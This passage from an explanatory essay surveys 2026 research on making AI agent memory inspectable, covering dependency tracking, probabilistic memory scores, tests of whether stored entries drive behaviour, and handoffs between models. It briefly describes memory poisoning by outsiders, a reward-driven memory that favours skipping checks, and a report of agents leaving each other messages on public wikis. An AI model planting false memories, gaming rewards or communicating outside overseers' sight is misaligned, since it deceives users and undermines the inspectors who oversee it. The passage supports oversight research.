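Researchers revived the idea in several agent memories in 2026. One is Tether, which Wang, Wu and colleagues built for agents that publish software (*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, 2026). Suppose an agent checks a library and records that it passed. The library uses an AI model that is trusted because of a security key. Weeks later, a user mentions that someone has revoked the key, without mentioning the library. The library would now fail the check, but the old record doesn't include the key.

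In simulated histories like this, an agent with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that would have failed because of something they depended on, even though every record had been true when the agent wrote it. Tether adds a list of what each verdict rests on. If anything on that list fails, or anything further back that it depends on, the software changes the verdict to "unsettled", which prompts the agent to check again. Tether cut the share published to 0.3%, with 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. Cancelling every verdict after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

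The agent never sees Tether's links, but an inspector could use them to find out why a verdict lapsed. The links are useful only if they are complete. When users mentioned the dependencies in a different conversation from the check, the share of failing items published rose to between 9% and 22%. The agent published 40 of the 81 failing items that had a missing link, compared with 1 of the 370 that had a complete chain.

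*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, gives each memory one of four labels: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. If a hotel sells out, the memory of its availability becomes superseded, a claim based on that memory needs verification, and a decision based on the claim becomes historical only. The system deletes nothing, because old entries can still correctly answer questions about the past. This is also true of entry 32, since the shop did refuse the refund. The researchers supplied the links between memories, claims and decisions by hand, so their tests don't show whether an agent could find them.

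Identifying which statements depend on each other is harder than tracing the effects of a retraction. Given the true dependencies, the verifier in *Grounded Continuation* (2026) found every statement that a retraction affected, and each search took less than a microsecond. But *TRACE* (2026) relies on a language model to propose dependencies and then confirm them. The model has to detect, for example, that a new destination can invalidate a recommendation while a conversation about trains does not. The paper acknowledges that this method may miss some implicit dependencies.

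### Memories with probabilities

Truth maintenance usually treats an entry as either supported or not. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, instead estimate how likely each memory is to help with the current task, and how uncertain that estimate is. A simple version of the calculation starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

estimate = (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

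A memory that helped the only time it was used scores 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. One that helped 97 times out of 100 scores 98 ÷ 102, or 96%. A plain success rate would have ranked the first memory higher, at 100%.

In the actual system, a small trained model estimates how much evidence there is for and against each memory, given the task. An inspector can see from these numbers how confident the system is, but not why. The numbers also measure a memory's usefulness rather than its truth. If the shop rewarded its agent for satisfied customers, the memory "pay without checking the date" might score very well.

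Probabilities also change slowly when a premise fails. Under the simple formula, the estimate for the memory with 97 successes would fall to 50% only after 94 failures in a row. Truth maintenance would withdraw a cancelled refund rule immediately. Gradual estimates seem better suited to advice, such as which search terms tend to work, than to facts that someone can cancel.

### Did the entry matter?

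An entry in the store shows what the agent recorded but doesn't show what made it act. The agent might have refused the refund because of something in the customer's message and never used entry 12. The edit test for a chain of thought works here too. The inspector could change 14 days to 30, remove entry 31, and see whether the agent now pays the refund.

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents explored a simulated world for 30 hours and kept notes. One of their later goals was to build as many towers as possible, but the world started with only enough blocks for two. Most of the agents had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced more blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two. Its scores on three other goals didn't change, so general damage to the files is unlikely to explain the drop.

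*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) replaced an agent's whole file of saved notes at the point where the agent lost its earlier context. Blank notes lowered its success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5. This shows that the contents mattered, but not which entries did. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) points out that attributing an agent's behavior to a particular stored fact takes additional controls. For example, an agent that picks option A may be responding to the option's score, name or position at the top of the list, so *ReplayLens* (2026) changes one of these at a time.

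The most worrying results come from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They tested agents that learn from two kinds of stored experience: full logs of past attempts and short lessons drawn from them. Erasing the logs or swapping in irrelevant ones usually made the agents much worse, but doing the same to the lessons often made almost no difference. In one system that stored only lessons, removing them lowered success on four kinds of web task, but replacing them with meaningless symbols had little effect. The agent seemed to benefit from having a block of text there, regardless of its content.

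Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They suggest that many lessons are too vague to guide an action, that models rely more on the current situation, and that for some tasks the model's existing knowledge is enough. This is a problem for inspectors because the lessons are what they would most like to read, and an agent could have sensible advice in its memory and not use it. Entries probably matter most when they contain information the agent can't get elsewhere, such as its progress on a job.

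### Could a different model take over?

The commenter who wanted agents to do small tasks from readable files also suggested another test, in which a different model takes over partway through a task and tries to finish it using the stored information. If it does much worse, the first model may have been storing information in a form that only it could use.

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) ran a version of this test for a different purpose, to measure how much work a new agent has to repeat. The researchers interrupted an agent built on Qwen at 181 points in 75 coding tasks. Another copy of Qwen or one of two other models then took over the partly edited code, with varying amounts of information about the interrupted run.

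| Information given to the new agent | Typical first prompt, in characters | Solved by Qwen | Solved by Gemma | Solved by Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 7,200 | 46% | 43% | 34% |
| Code and full log | 87,000 | 53% | 49% | 49% |
| Code and prose notes | 9,800 | 51% | 44% | 44% |
| Code and structured notes | 10,000 | 51% | 44% | 45% |

The test needs a baseline because Qwen solved almost half the tasks without any notes (first row). Finishing the job is therefore weak evidence that the notes were adequate, and the amount of repeated work is more informative. Full logs cut the typical number of steps by 57% to 59%, and notes cut it by 20% to 46%. Structured notes did no better than prose notes overall.

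*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from structure. GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 52% of tasks when given a structured record, 43% when given a prose summary of about the same length, and 58% when given the full history. The structured record's advantage over the summary arose partly because the researchers cut some summaries short, but a smaller advantage remained when they excluded those cases.

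The researchers also compared structured records with the most recent part of the conversation. All six models met every requirement more often with the structured record. But when the reported order status also had to match, five of the six did worse with the structured record, though most of those differences could be due to chance. Models also sometimes misused a complete record. In one task, the record stated that an earlier agent had already changed a delivery address, but two models changed it again.

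The result can also depend on the models involved. *AgentBaton* (2026) found that passing the history as a log file generally worked well when a cheaper model handed over to a more capable one. When the more capable model handed over to the cheaper one, the best format varied. The successors in all these experiments were models, so a successful handover shows that a particular model could use the store, but not that a person could.

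### When the notes leave out what mattered

Long jobs may involve many handovers, each with a fresh summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested such handovers with 56 small games whose rules the players had to discover. One agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In a separate chain, eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The designers could state all the rules of any game within that limit.

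By the end, the chain of agents had learned about as much as the single agent had after four rounds, or after fewer than four for two of the six models. Giving each new agent the full record removed this loss, so switching agents didn't cause it. For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous one. In the games where their loss was largest, letting the summary writer consult the full record recovered 70% to 82% of it, even though the next agent still saw only 300 characters.

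Asking for a structured ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open didn't help. Liu explains that an early player may see a clue without recognising it as one, so it never gets into the notes and nobody can combine it with later clues. The games were artificial, and the loss may be much larger or smaller in real work. But inspectors can have the same problem, because they may later need a detail that seemed unimportant when the agent wrote its summary. Companies should therefore keep the original record and write new summaries from it.

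### Too much to read, and too easy to plant

Keeping everything can leave an inspector with too much to read. In the Tether experiments, the rival memory A-Mem supplied about 39,000 characters of notes for each request, compared with 2,400 for Tether. That is roughly 6,500 words a request, so an inspector reviewing 100 decisions would have to read about 650,000 words. The notes nearly always mentioned the relevant failure, but the agent still published about 9% of the items affected by a failure further back.

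Embeddings also make memory harder to inspect. A person can usually read the text stored beside each embedding but can't tell from its numbers why a search returned one entry and missed another. A store containing only embeddings, which is closer to Drexler's proposal, wouldn't have any text to read.

False entries can also come from outsiders. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a false memory can enter during an ordinary conversation and affect the agent long afterwards, so checking the current prompt won't remove it. One defence is to tie each entry to its origin and block any action whose justification leads back to an untrusted source. Another is to limit what each source is trusted to establish. For example, the shop could accept a supplier's email as evidence about stock but never about refund policy. That rule would have prevented the mistake in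 entry 12, although nobody intended to deceive the agent in that case.

For this to work, the scaffold has to fill in the source, time and author. If the model filled them in, text that fooled it about a claim might also fool it about where the claim came from. The agent also shouldn't be able to rewrite old entries, because then an inspector couldn't rely on the history. A company can apply these rules only to memory stores it knows about. In September 2026, there were reports that OpenAI agents had left messages for each other on public wikis.

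If a customer asks the shop to erase her data, deleting the original entry may not be enough, because the agent may already have used it in a summary or a conclusion about someone else's order. *MemShift* (2026) found that withdrawing consent for such derived entries requires a full list of what they depend on. A log of what the agent read only approximates this list, presumably because an agent doesn't use everything it reads. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) recommends letting users correct and delete the links between memories as well as the memories.

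Researchers have paid less attention to these questions than to making memory work. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on controlling it, undoing its effects or removing it. They suggest asking, for every stored item, what it may authorise, who may use it and for which tasks, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether its effects can be reversed, and whether it is evidence or an instruction.

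### Fields or sentences?

Structure helps an inspector most with questions that cover many entries, such as which decisions relied on a particular email, or what the agent thought the refund period was on 4 June. In Adam's tests, labelled records worked far better than plain files for questions like the first, which need a complete list.

Plain notes are easier to read when the question is about a single case. A sentence such as "the supplier's email mentions 14 days, which I take to be our new refund period" shows the agent's mistake. Entry 12 gives the claim and its source but not the reasoning that connected them. Prose can also include doubts and odd observations that fit no field. In Liu's games, raising the limit from 300 to 1,500 characters more than doubled one model's score where it had lost the most, probably because the model could pass on its observations as well as its conclusions.

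A memory entry can combine structured fields with ordinary prose. Tether stores each fact as an ordinary sentence with a few fields attached. In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, software fills in what it can establish from the logs, such as which files changed and which test ran last, and the agent describes the rest. For the refund agent, the scaffold could supply the source, time and author, and the agent could add a sentence explaining why it thought the email applied.
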